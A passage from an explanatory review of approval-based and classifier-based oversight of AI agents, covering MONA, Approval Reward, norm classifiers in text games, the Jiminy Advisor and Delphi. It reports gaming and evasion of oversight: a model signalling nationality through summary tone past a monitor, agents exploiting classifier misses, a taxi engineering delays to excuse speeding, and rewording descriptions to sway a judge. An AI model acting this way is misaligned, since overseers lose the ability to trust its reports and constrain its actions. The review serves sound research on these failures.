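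That result relied on exact approval scores, which a real overseer could not supply. Heath replaced them with the difference between the outputs of two trained classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating. The best run with calibrated classifiers produced no cheating, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original work, so the agent had probably not learned enough to do the task. It could barely push one box into a hole, so the lack of cheating is not good evidence that it would not cheat with more training.

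How the overseer forms its approval strongly affected whether the model cheated. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of a model finish each case, and used the quality of its decision as the approval score for the summary. The model in training learned to hint at nationality through the sentiment of its summaries, the frozen copy picked up the hints, and the cheating returned. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer and not on how it turns out. But agents trained this way will also miss good plans that no overseer would understand. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found "Move 37", which baffled top players when the program AlphaGo played it against the Go champion Lee Sedol and later turned out to be brilliant.

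MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as a chatbot flattering its user, which can earn approval immediately. Filan raised another objection, which he credits to the researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer who approves a step has to imagine where it leads, and can be wrong. For example, an overseer might approve the first paragraph of an AI's book because the book seems likely to sell, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. The approval would then favour a bad long-term plan even though no later reward is involved.

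Filan also asked why MONA had worked on the programming task, since trivial tests are correct too and should earn full marks. Lindner answered that the language model grading the tests probably gave thorough ones higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner thinks this grader is a realistic stand-in for a person who finds trivial tests odd without knowing why. That is plausible, but the result then depends on the overseer's taste as well as the short horizon.

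### Approval Reward

People can care about the approval of someone who is absent, dead or fictional. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motivation, attributes this to an innate drive he calls "Approval Reward". He argues in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) that the drive is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. A person's brain produces a reward when the other person seems pleased with them, and the opposite when the other person seems displeased. The response then generalises to situations in which they only imagine what the other person would think.

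Byrnes attributes many behaviours to this drive, including seeking credit, avoiding blame and wanting status. Approval from friends and admired people counts most, so a 13-year-old copies 17-year-olds and ignores 40-year-olds. Imagined approval is weaker than real approval but always available, and Byrnes thinks most people turn to it constantly without noticing. Someone who follows a norm in private feels a little of the pleasure that an admired person's approval would bring, and Byrnes identifies this feeling with pride. The feeling persists even when the person knows that nobody will find out, just as someone may still fear a spider they know is sealed in a box.

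This is a hypothesis, supported mainly by everyday examples and introspection. Byrnes proposes a brain circuit to explain it, but nobody has yet identified the cells involved.

He contrasts Approval Reward with a button that a designer secretly presses whenever a robot follows a rule. He predicts that such a robot would come to want people to *notice* it following rules, and would cheat when they could not. Similarly, Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2026 that further reinforcement learning made models side more with their grader. Unlike the button, which responds to the robot's behaviour, Approval Reward responds to what a person is thinking, so it can penalise a dishonest plan before the person acts on it.

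Byrnes's *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) connects this to Christiano's proposal. In its example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But as soon as Alex thinks of this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, which gives him a reason to drop it. Byrnes builds on an earlier analysis by Abram Demski. An agent that tries to obtain a good evaluation in the future has a reason to manipulate the evaluator. Judging plans by the evaluator's present standards removes that reason, because a person who has not been brainwashed would rate a plan to brainwash them very low.

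### Building the drive into a machine

Byrnes imagines a future AI that learns the way the human brain does, with a reward function that programmers write. The reward from approval would roughly be the product of three quantities: how far the agent counts someone as a friend, how important the encounter is, and how good or bad that person seems to feel about the agent. If such a purchasing agent considered falsifying the records, it would picture Hugh's disgust, which would make the third quantity negative and lower the plan's value.

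Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes three things programmers would need to give an AI such drives. First, the reward function must identify which of the AI's internal concepts represent human feelings. Byrnes leans towards letting the AI form these concepts by watching people, for instance on video, and having programmers find and label them afterwards. Second, the AI must use these concepts when it deals with people. Programmers could use face and speech detectors to check that it is attending to a person, and a small reward to encourage it to do so. Third, the AI must talk with real people who react to what it does. Programmers could choose whose reactions count.

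He would leave out the human drives to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to pick fights, but keep a drive to share other people's pleasure and pain. He thinks that drive alone could lead a powerful AI to strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this by making the AI care about what people would think of its methods.

### Why Byrnes doubts that it would be safe

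Byrnes says he has "strong concerns" that Approval Reward won't work in a powerful AI, though he has no proof that it can't. In the *Notes*, he presents the question as a debate between an optimist and a pessimist, and the pessimist makes several good points.

One worry concerns power. When Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligent AI could make plans that carried no realistic risk of getting caught, and might then have nothing to restrain it. If it still wanted admiration, it could alter people's brains to make them adore it. The optimist answers that fear of exposure doesn't fully explain Byrnes's honesty. He worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet annoying people hardly bothers him when he is sure he is right. This suggests that he cares about being honest as well as about his reputation.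 Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in certain set-ups.

Another problem arises during learning. Whenever Hugh approves of something the AI has done, the AI has come across well, whether or not it was honest. Seeming honest is therefore easier to learn than being honest, and Byrnes expects an AI to learn it first. So he has more hope for pride that grows out of something the AI already likes. For example, an AI with a built-in dislike of confusion might come to admire people who explain things clearly, and then take pride in doing the same. He calls the resulting plan his favourite but expects it to fail.

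The programmers would also have to decide when to stop correcting the AI's sense of what people approve of, and Byrnes finds both stopping and never stopping unacceptable. If they never stop, the AI may reach situations where the correction signal no longer tracks what the programmers meant. If they stop, the AI's old reactions may come to mean something different as the world changes and its understanding of the world changes too.

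Byrnes's argument is about a kind of AI that nobody has built, and it leaves open the case of the language models that companies already use as agents. He accepts that today's models behave somewhat as if they had Approval Reward, because they learn from human writing, but he takes no position on whether this will last as they become more powerful.

### Can approval explain how enforcement begins?

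A reader of Byrnes's work accepted that Approval Reward could explain why people follow norms, but not why they began to enforce them. Suppose nobody has ever punished dishonesty, and I see someone lie. I have no reason to expect approval for punishing the liar, since nobody has learned to see punishment as a sign of the punisher's honesty. If approval is everyone's only motive, nobody punishes liars and the practice never starts. The harm done by a breach could explain some early punishments, but people also punish harmless breaches, such as wearing unfashionable clothes.

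Byrnes replied with a two-step model. The first step doesn't assume any norms. For example, Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will choose one. By arguing for sushi, Beth makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice gets angry and starts to treat Beth as an enemy. Such conflicts are common, and everyone learns from them that people get angry at those who do things they dislike.

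In the second step, people use that pattern as a signal. For example, Carol admires Doris, who values honesty. If Carol gets angry at Ella for lying, Doris will infer that Carol values honesty too. Carol expects this and finds the prospect rewarding. The prospect of approval can therefore motivate Carol to punish as a third party, and to enforce a harmless fashion in the same way.

The reader found this plausible, and it explains how punishment could spread from quarrels to arbitrary norms. It also supports the original point, because anger starts the process and approval only extends it. Byrnes has not worked out in detail how Alice comes to see Beth as an enemy. The role of anger matters for AI design because he would leave the hostile drives out of an AI. Machines with only the friendly drives might learn to enforce norms by copying people who already do so, but a society of only such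 machines might never start enforcing them.

### A real overseer or an imagined one

Christiano's Arthur also imagines Hugh, in that it predicts a rating he will probably never give. But Hugh is a living person and can correct the prediction. Christiano wants Hugh to have Arthur consult him occasionally when the stakes are high, even when Arthur already knows the answer. Arthur will then sometimes also ask when it mistakenly thinks it knows.

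Nobody can correct Alex in this way if the person he admires is dead or is a cartoon character. The researcher Wei Dai raised this problem in reply to Byrnes. If imagined approval drifts away from what is good, no feedback corrects it. People may also be able to choose a more convenient judge. One of Byrnes's readers reported replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered with a fictional type of their own choosing, and then feeling proud of selfish acts. This is a single anecdote, but an AI that could edit its own imagined judge could do the same more easily.

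An advantage of an imagined judge is that an agent gains nothing by deceiving it, since a judge who doesn't exist can't read falsified records or be brainwashed. A real overseer can be deceived, and training the agent on that person's later reactions rewards the deception. In Smith's terms, such training teaches the love of praise, while using a well-informed imagined judge comes closer to teaching the love of praiseworthiness.

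A designer could combine the two. The agent would test each plan against its current model of Hugh, and Hugh would correct the model by rating proposed actions before he sees any results. Deciding how often to ask him would still be hard. If Arthur consults Hugh about ten invoices a year, its model of him may go out of date. If it consults him about every invoice, it gets thousands of chances to learn which descriptions he accepts, and Hugh ends up doing the work Arthur was supposed to take over.

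## Norm classifiers that steer reinforcement learning agents

If the retailer doesn't want its purchasing agent to keep consulting Hugh, it could collect people's judgments once, as text, and train a classifier on them. The classifier would read a description of an action and return a score for how likely people are to call it wrong. From 2021 onwards, several research groups attached such classifiers to agents that were learning to play text games, in which the player reads a description of a scene and responds with short commands. Many of these games reward theft and violence, so an agent trained only to score points may learn to steal.

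### From a description to a decision

On each turn, a program describes each available action in a sentence, such as "I take the key." The classifier scores each sentence and flags any action that scores above a threshold. The designer has to decide where to apply the penalty for flagged actions.

Reward shaping puts it into the signal the agent learns from:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − k × flag(a)

Here r(s, a) is the game's reward for action *a* in situation *s*, k is the size of the penalty, and flag(a) is 1 if the classifier flags the action and 0 if it doesn't.

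Policy shaping leaves the reward alone and changes the agent's choice. Many agents learn a value Q(s, a) for each action, which estimates all the reward they will collect from then on if they take it. Policy shaping marks down the flagged actions just before the agent chooses:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − k × flag(a)

Suppose an agent needs a shopkeeper's key. Stealing it has a task value of 6, asking for it has a value of 4 because it takes longer, and any action the classifier flags loses 10. If the classifier flags the theft, stealing drops to −4 and the agent asks. If the classifier misses the theft, the agent steals, just as it would with no classifier. The classifier could easily miss it, because "I take the key" doesn't mention whose key it is. If the classifier flags the theft but wrongly flags asking as well, stealing scores −4 and asking scores −6, so the agent still steals.

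Both kinds of shaping give the same answer for a single decision like this one, but they differ over the course of training. An agent with reward shaping has to steal, probably many times, before it learns to avoid stealing, while policy shaping can prevent the theft on the first turn. But the policy-shaped agent may still value the theft at 6, and would then steal if someone removed the classifier. Reward shaping also lets the classifier take an action's outcome into account, which matters when a harmless-sounding command turns out to poison somebody.

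A designer can also drop the threshold and subtract k times the classifier's probability, which is the disapproval rule from the first section with k as the weight. If k is 10 and the classifier gives asking a probability of zero, the agent steals whenever the classifier gives the theft a probability below 0.2.

### A comic strip as a source of norms

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) took the classifier in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* from earlier work on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip. Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well, so the text is already labeled. The classifier had reached up to 90% accuracy on the strip, and 83% and 85% on two other collections of text.

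The researchers built three small game worlds to test it. In Superhero World, the hero can beat up an informant and shoot some bank robbers, or do the informant a favour and talk the robbers into surrendering, which takes more steps. In Clerk World, a post office worker earns reward for stamping forms and loses one form's reward each time they stop to help someone.

The researchers multiplied the scores instead of subtracting them. For example, one reward-shaped agent received the task reward times the difference between the classifier's scores for "acceptable" and "unacceptable". In Superhero World, an agent trained on task reward alone came to favour the violent route. The reward-shaped agents almost always took the peaceful route, and all the agents reached the maximum task score.

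In Clerk World, which was harder, the reward-shaped agents helped almost nobody. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest this was probably because the classifier's contribution was too small to make up for the forms lost by helping. Their formula suggests a simpler reason. It multiplies the task reward by the classifier's score, and helping earns no task reward, so the shaped reward for helping is also zero. The policy-shaped agent did help people, and finished with about 40% of the best task score. Clerk World contains no plainly harmful actions, so the agent lost task score by helping people rather than by avoiding harm. The researchers measured the share of normative actions and did not report a percentage fall in harm.

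The classifier was unreliable outside the comic strip. On average, it gave shooting the robbers a higher probability of being acceptable (0.32) than unacceptable (0.29), and walking south a higher probability of being unacceptable (0.37) than acceptable (0.28). Crowd workers had written three descriptions of each action. With one set, a reward-shaped agent that otherwise strongly preferred peaceful actions mixed them with violent ones.

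### Adventure games with a conscience

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) moved to testing agents in full-length games. Annotators spent six months reading the source code of 25 commercial adventure games and labelled the morally significant actions by severity, from 1 to 3. In expert playthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned reward were immoral.

The researchers kept these labels for testing. They steered the agent with a language model trained on short everyday moral scenarios, using policy shaping with a penalty of 10, which was large enough to work as a ban. The average immorality score per game fell from 3.13 to 1.90, while the agent's progress barely changed, from 3.68% of the available points to 3.64%. The paper reports a 64% fall in immorality, but its own averages give 39%. Reward shaping, with a penalty of 0.5, lowered the immorality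 score only to 2.15.

These agents played too poorly to show whether a conscience lowers an agent's score. They collected less than 4% of the points, so they rarely reached the puzzles where they would have to steal to progress. A better player would encounter more immoral actions that earn points, and refusing to take them could lower its score considerably.

A later agent, GALAD, uses the classifier at an earlier stage. A player of these games can type almost anything, so a small language model first proposes a few commands and the agent chooses among them. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, trained this proposer on commands from other games, and gave each example a weight of

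1 − P(bad)

where the probability came from Delphi, a language model trained to predict people's moral judgments. The proposer therefore learned less from harmful commands and was less likely to suggest them. This also saved computation, because Delphi was about a hundred times larger than the proposer and did not have to run on every turn.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues report that their agent, GALAD, does 25% less harm per point of progress than the policy-shaped agent from the 2021 study. Total harm fell by 15%, from 1.48 to 1.26, and progress rose from 3.39% to 3.76%. Adding reward shaping with a smaller version of Delphi raised GALAD's total harm to 1.53 and reduced its progress to 2.45%. The researchers suggest that balancing task reward against a noisy penalty makes learning harder, and that it is easier to teach an agent what not to do before it starts on the task.

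Their harm scores ignore severity, which is why the policy-shaped agent scores 1.48 here and 1.90 in the original study. They had reason to leave severity out, because crowd workers who read 210 of the labelled scenes in context agreed with the original good-or-bad label 67% of the time, but with the full label, including severity, only 24% of the time. Some apparent classifier error may therefore be disagreement among people.

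### MACHIAVELLI

Pan and colleagues released the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in 2023. It has 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes, and its labels cover the pursuit of power, harm to other characters' well-being, and ethical violations such as deception and killing. According to the summary in *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained on reward alone achieved the most but behaved the worst, and language models such as GPT-4 also faced a sharp trade-off between achievement and ethical behavior.

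Pan and colleagues also trained an agent with an "artificial conscience", a classifier that penalized harmful actions during training. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) reran this agent on ten of the games. The conscience reduced violations from 162 to 106, on a scale where a random agent scores 100, and lowered the agent's share of the available points from 29.7% to 27.7%.

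| Agent with a classifier | Compared with | Harm | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk World, policy shaping | Best score observed | Not measured | About 60% lower |
| Jiminy Cricket games, policy shaping | Same agent, no classifier | 39% lower | 1% lower |
| GALAD | Policy-shaped agent | 15% lower | 11% higher |
| MACHIAVELLI, artificial conscience (ten games) | Agent trained on reward alone | 35% lower | 7% lower |

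Mujtaba and colleagues wanted to steer an agent without retraining it. They took agents trained only to score points and blended their choices with a classifier's:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of taking action *a*, and α sets how much influence the classifier has. Each kind of behaviour had its own separately trained classifier, so a designer could target deception or killing separately.

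With α at 0.5, violations averaged 100 and the agent earned 15.6% of the points. With α at 1, where the classifier makes every choice, violations averaged 95 and the score was 11.9%, about what random play earns. The researchers present these results as better alignment than the artificial conscience achieved. On total violations it is a poor tradeoff, since the agent at 0.5 earned over 40% fewer points than the conscience agent and committed only about 5% fewer violations. The method is easier to justify when a designer cares about one kind of harm, such as killing, which fell from 162 to 50 with α at 1.

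False alarms may explain part of this drawback. The classifiers were right about 89% of the time on average, but some harms are very rare. The data included only about 100 examples of killing and almost 20,000 of other actions. At 89% accuracy, a classifier would catch about 90 killings but wrongly flag roughly 2,000 other actions.

When the researchers used the classifiers to steer the agent in the opposite direction, they undid much of the artificial conscience's training, and deception and killing returned almost to their original levels. Whoever controls the classifier can therefore worsen the agent's behavior as easily as improve it.

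Mujtaba and colleagues used language models only for comparison in this 2025 study. They prompted Llama 2 7B, a small model, to behave ethically, which reduced its violations from 104 to 97. The model scored little better than random play with or without the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The normative module of Wynn and colleagues is closer to a classifier for a language model agent, except that it rewrites a message instead of scoring it. Such agents already plan in text, so no separate step is needed to put their actions into words. But the agent then writes the description that the evaluator reads, and it can try many wordings.

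### How an agent can exploit a classifier's mistakes

A classifier that catches 90% of harmful actions sounds fairly safe. But an agent doesn't pick harmful actions at random. It takes the most valuable action that gets past the classifier. Suppose there are ten ways to steal the key, each worth more than asking, and the classifier has a 10% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is

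1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

With thirty ways, the chance is about 96%. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true figures would probably be lower, but the problem still grows with the number of options the agent can search. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive or knowing that the classifier exists.

Hendrycks and colleagues measured how much harm resulted from classifier errors. When they replaced the classifier with the games' own labels, immorality fell from 1.90 to 0.13, and progress was still 3.52%. So almost all the harm that remained under policy shaping was avoidable, and the agent caused it because the classifier had failed to flag it. Their classifier was right only 63.4% of the time on a hard set of moral questions, and it scored each command without the surrounding scene.

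This shows that misses matter, but not that agents seek them out. Ammanabrolu and colleagues provide a hint that they might. When they gave the policy-shaped agent a proposer trained on more data, which offered it better commands, its progress rose from 3.39% to 3.62%. Its harm rose much more, from 1.48 to 2.16, with the same kind of classifier in place. This could happen if a wider choice includes more harmful commands that the classifier passes. The researchers attribute the increase in harm to a bias towards harm in the new data, and their result can't separate the two explanations.

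An agent may also switch to a harm that nobody is penalising. In the MACHIAVELLI games, Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and physical harm tended to go down when deception and spying went up. They attribute this to how often the games offer a lie as the alternative to a murder. The lie may well be the better choice, but a designer who counted only killings would not notice the increase in deception.

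The loan experiment in the previous section, where the model conveyed nationality through tone, is still the clearest case of a model getting information past a monitor. An experimenter could test for exploitation directly by comparing how often a classifier misses harmful actions drawn at random with how often it misses harmful actions that a trained agent prefers. If the second rate were much higher, accuracy on an ordinary test set would be a poor guide to safety. People could then label the agent's preferred actions and retrain the classifier on them, though the agent would then search for harmful actions that the new classifier misses.

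### Rules and arguments instead of a classifier

A classifier trained on thousands of judgments also doesn't show whose judgment it has followed. The Jiminy Advisor keeps stakeholders separate by representing each one with its own set of explicit rules. It uses formal argumentation, a branch of logic for working out which arguments to accept when some defeat others.

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) gives the example of a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where it is illegal. The home can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police. Under the parents' rules, it should tell them but not the police. The law requires a report to the police. The manufacturer wants to protect its customers' privacy unless the law demands otherwise. The teenager argues that medical use is legal, but the home's observation that the use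 is recreational defeats this argument.

Two consistent positions remain, one for calling the police and one against. To choose between them, the researchers rank the values behind the arguments, with legality at the top and health at the bottom. One way of comparing the positions then favours calling the police, and another leaves them tied. In this example, the argumentation removes a bad argument, but resolving the main conflict depends on a ranking that the researchers had to supply.

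*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) makes such rankings a last resort. The advisor first checks whether the arguments already settle the matter. If they don't, it pools the stakeholders' rules, so that one party's expertise can fill a gap in another's. If that fails too, it applies rules about whose view takes priority in that context. It can explain its advice by listing which arguments defeated which. However, stakeholders have to foresee the sensitive situations and write rules for them, which is the problem of incomplete contracts again.

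The advisor recommends an action before the agent acts and cannot learn from what happens next. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, connects a modified version of this advisor to a learning agent. The designer writes the norms or identifies them with an existing method. A separate algorithm learns the exceptions from records of behaviour and arranges them as arguments for and against applying each norm.

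During training, the supervisor examines the situation that results from each action. If the agent has breached a norm and no exception holds up in the argument, the supervisor sends it a violation signal of −1. The agent learns to estimate future reward and future violations separately. Among the actions with the fewest expected violations, it chooses the one with the highest expected reward.

In Alcaraz's example, a self-driving taxi sees a passenger by the road, with a parking space nearby. Stopping on the road has an expected reward of 100 and one expected violation. Driving to the space at 70 km/h, which is over the limit, has an expected reward of 80 and also one expected violation. Driving there at 50 km/h has an expected reward of 60, and at 30 km/h the expected reward is 40, both with no expected violations. The taxi drives to the space at 50 km/h.

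Alcaraz rejects subtracting a penalty from the reward because a large enough reward can always outweigh it. In the example of the shopkeeper's key, a penalty of 10 deters a theft worth 6, but a theft worth 15 would still score 5 after the penalty and beat asking. An agent that puts avoiding violations first would ask in both cases. It would also give up any amount of reward to avoid a tiny risk of a minor breach, so Alcaraz adds an optional tolerance. With a tolerance of one violation, a simulated taxi took a short cut across the pavement.

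The simulations used a ten-by-ten grid and norms against driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, the taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points and broke none of the norms. This was much cleaner than any classifier's result in the text games, but the world was tiny, and the norms and exceptions were already in a form the supervisor could check. Alcaraz separately tested the algorithm that learns exceptions.

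The agent could exploit even correct rules. In one version of the simulation, the taxi could delay a pickup without penalty, and it was allowed to speed with a passenger in the evening because the passenger was running late. The taxi learned to wait until evening so that it could drive fast. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and proposes ways to limit it. The supervisor had applied its rules correctly, so better labelling would not have helped. To catch the problem, someone would have had to notice that the taxi had caused the delay that excused its speeding.

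## Delphi, a language model trained to predict people's moral judgments

Delphi, the language model that supplied the judgments for GALAD, can judge almost any action that a person can describe in a sentence, whereas Alcaraz's supervisor could judge only the situations that its few rules covered. For "helping a friend" Delphi returns "it's good", and for "helping a friend spread fake news" it returns "it's bad". The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put Delphi online in October 2021, and the public sent it more than four million queries.

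### Where the judgments came from

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million examples that they took from existing collections and converted to a common format. About 87% come from Social Chemistry, for which crowd workers read everyday situations from sources such as the Dear Abby advice column and the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and wrote rules of thumb, for instance that running the blender at 5am is rude. Most of the rest are short scenarios chosen to be uncontroversial, stories with a moral and an immoral way of reaching the same goal, and social media posts that workers had labelled for offensiveness. Jiang and colleagues included the posts to counter racism and sexism in the other data.

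People made fewer than 1.7 million judgments, and a program rewrote each one in several forms, for example as a question or with more background. Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules became about 1.45 million examples this way. The journal version of the paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), describes the people who made the judgments as mainly educated, white crowd workers in the United States.

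Delphi uses two main formats. In the free-form format, it labels a described action positive, discretionary (up to the individual) or negative, and adds a short phrase such as "it's rude". In the yes/no format, it outputs agreement or disagreement with a statement such as "women cannot be scientists". To produce statements that should get disagreement, the researchers used a program to reverse the workers' rules, so that "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" became "it is rude to protect the feelings of others".

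The base model was UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5 with extra training on common-sense questions. Jiang and colleagues chose it because they thought moral judgment often depends on practical knowledge, such as what happens when a child touches a live socket with a coin. The extra training made almost no difference. A thousandth of the Norm Bank, about 1,400 examples, was enough for 86.9% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for all of it. T5 probably already had much of the relevant knowledge, and training on the Norm Bank may largely have taught it to express that knowledge as labels.

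### What the accuracy figures measure

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was 92.8% accurate on held-out examples. This is the share of its written answers that a majority of three crowd workers found plausible, averaged over the two formats. Its scores for choosing a label vary more.

| Test | Delphi | GPT-3 with 30 examples | Always guessing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form, three labels | 80.4% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
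| Free-form, negative or not | 93.5% | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| Yes/no statements | 98.0% | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Written answers rated plausible | 92.8% | 82.8% | – |

The second row is the most relevant for an evaluator that only has to flag bad actions. The researchers had a fair reason to merge the other two labels, since people can reasonably disagree over whether eating an apple is good or merely allowed.

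The paper's introduction compares Delphi's 92.8% with 60.2% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but the two figures measure different things. The GPT-3 figure is its accuracy at choosing labels without examples. When GPT-3 was given 30 examples and people rated its written answers, it scored 82.8%. The journal version adds GPT-4, which scored 79.5% without examples. GPT-3's accuracy at telling negative actions apart from others was 52.3% without examples and 68.9% with them, so GPT-4 would probably have come closer to Delphi if it had seen some. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training alone does not let a language model fully predict people's moral judgments. That is true of the models they tested, but part of the gap may exist because only Delphi had learned in detail how the Norm Bank was labelled.

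### Rewordings and unusual situations

A moral judgment can change with one added detail. The researchers wrote 259 situations to test this, and Delphi judged 88.7% of them correctly, while GPT-3's best result was 75.4%. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It disapproved of mowing the lawn late at night, but not if you live in the middle of nowhere.

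Delphi's judgments also changed with details that should make no difference. It rated practising the drums as okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It rated torturing a cat "in secret" as cruel, but torturing it "if others don't see it" as okay. It also rated genocide as okay "if it creates jobs", apparently because job creation usually appears alongside good actions. A purchasing agent that wrote its own descriptions of its actions might learn to get late payment approved by adding that it protects jobs.

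Jiang and colleagues built a second system, Delphi-Hybrid, to catch these errors. It splits a description into parts and writes several paraphrases, which Delphi judges separately. It adds judgments from explicit rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's principles, such as "do not kill". An optimisation step then discards judgments that conflict with the rest, and the majority of the remaining judgments decides the answer. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on hard, morally charged questions from Delphi's public users, but fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. People can also see which judgments led to the answer and correct them.

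### Bias and the public release

To measure social bias, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, producing statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm 1.3% of them. The failure rate was 6.1% for groups defined by wealth or class, and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore have occurred because Delphi treated the statements as claims about how the world is.

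At launch, GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong* reported that Delphi agreed with human norms 92.1% of the time. Visitors asked it harder questions than whether it agreed with statements of principle, and soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. It also approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children and objected only at $15 billion. A disclaimer appeared on the website within days, followed shortly by terms that users had to accept.

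The researchers then collected about 200,000 new judgments on 78,131 queries from the public, many of them about race, gender and other identities. They trained an improved version, Delphi+, which failed to affirm 0.7% of the rights statements and did about as well as Delphi on the Norm Bank.

### Guiding other systems

GALAD used Delphi's scores to decide how much a smaller model should learn from each command. Jiang and colleagues also tried using them at the moment of choice. A language model, GPT-2, wrote five possible next sentences for a story. Delphi read the story so far with each sentence added and gave it a score of

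P(positive) − P(negative)

The system usually kept the sentence with the highest score and repeated the process until the story was complete. In one story, a boy sees children playing handball near his house. With Delphi's guidance, he asks his parents whether he can join in. When the system instead chose sentences using a classifier that favours cheerful text, the boy is happy to have made the other children jealous.

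Across 100 stories, raters scored the Delphi-guided ones 12.1% to 30.5% higher than the best alternative on qualities such as care and fairness, and about the same on writing. The comparison with the cheerful-text classifier shows that Delphi did more than select happy endings. But GPT-2 was not optimized to get a high score from Delphi, so the experiment doesn't show how reliable Delphi's judgments would be for an agent that was.

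### The case against learning ethics from crowd labels

Talat, Blix and colleagues argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022) that systems like Delphi would be "unsafe at any accuracy". Jiang and colleagues had already used a revision of their own paper to reply to an earlier version of the critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021).

Talat and colleagues object that Delphi can at best imitate the judgments of the people who labelled its data, as they were at the time. They also reject averaging as a way to settle moral questions. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can come very close, because the ox has a weight that someone can check. But a majority view about morality may be a common prejudice, and their example is hostility to Roma people in parts of Europe.

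Jiang and colleagues accept that their annotators were a narrow group, and reply that no dataset can represent every viewpoint at once. They also compare averaging moral judgments to averaging a crowd's guesses at the number of marbles in a jar. If moral truths exist, they suggest, the average of many judgments might approach them, and if not, it still describes what people share. They take no position on whether such truths exist. The comparison is weak support for averaging, which cancels only the errors that people make independently. Adding more annotators would not remove a prejudice that most of them share.

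Talat and colleagues also object that a short description leaves out much of what people use to judge a real situation. They cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. Short texts are also often ambiguous. In "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", the cheeseburger could be the weapon or something the victim has. Some of Delphi's judgments aren't moral judgments. For example, it calls drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is health advice.

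Jiang and colleagues leave longer and more complex situations to future work. They defend a broad definition of moral judgment by arguing that psychologists have found no clear line between moral and conventional norms. That argument justifies including judgments about etiquette better than it justifies including judgments about allergies. An agent that gave "bad for your health" and "unfair to a supplier" the same penalty would be mixing two different kinds of reason.

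The most serious objection is that Delphi turns a description of people's opinions into a moral judgment. Its creators say it describes what people believe without endorsing it. Talat and colleagues answer that a system that outputs "it's wrong" is making a moral judgment, whatever its creators intended. The crowd workers have no control over how Delphi uses their answers, and no particular person holds the resulting judgment or has to defend it to people who disagree.

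Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which reports moral opinions from many countries without telling anyone to adopt them. The comparison shows that a system can predict opinions without endorsing them. But a survey also reports who answered, when, and what share of them agreed, whereas Delphi returns only a judgment such as "it's wrong". Its designers could add much of this information by changing the output to something like "most US crowd workers in 2020 would call this wrong".

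Wording Delphi's output better would not help when it goes straight to another program. In the story experiment, the sentence with the best score was used, so the predicted opinion decided the outcome. Jiang and colleagues say that people should decide whether and how automated systems use such predictions. That makes the designer who connects Delphi to an agent responsible, which seems right, but the designer then has to justify using these annotators' opinions to guide the agent.

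Talat and colleagues also argue that contradictory judgments cannot produce a usable ethical standard. The reply to this objection is stronger, because moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and revise them until they fit together, a method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. But Delphi has no such revision step, as its creators partly concede. Delphi-Hybrid removes contradictions among its own judgments of a single action, but this does not resolve disagreements between people.

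As an alternative, Talat and colleagues suggest building in safety features directly, since a seat belt protects people without understanding ethics. This is good advice for hazards that designers can foresee, but according to the argument from incomplete contracts, they can't foresee every hazard.

### When people split 60 to 40

Suppose the small supplier delivered a month late, and the purchasing agent considers paying a month late in return. In the relevant community, 60% of people would call this wrong and 40% acceptable.

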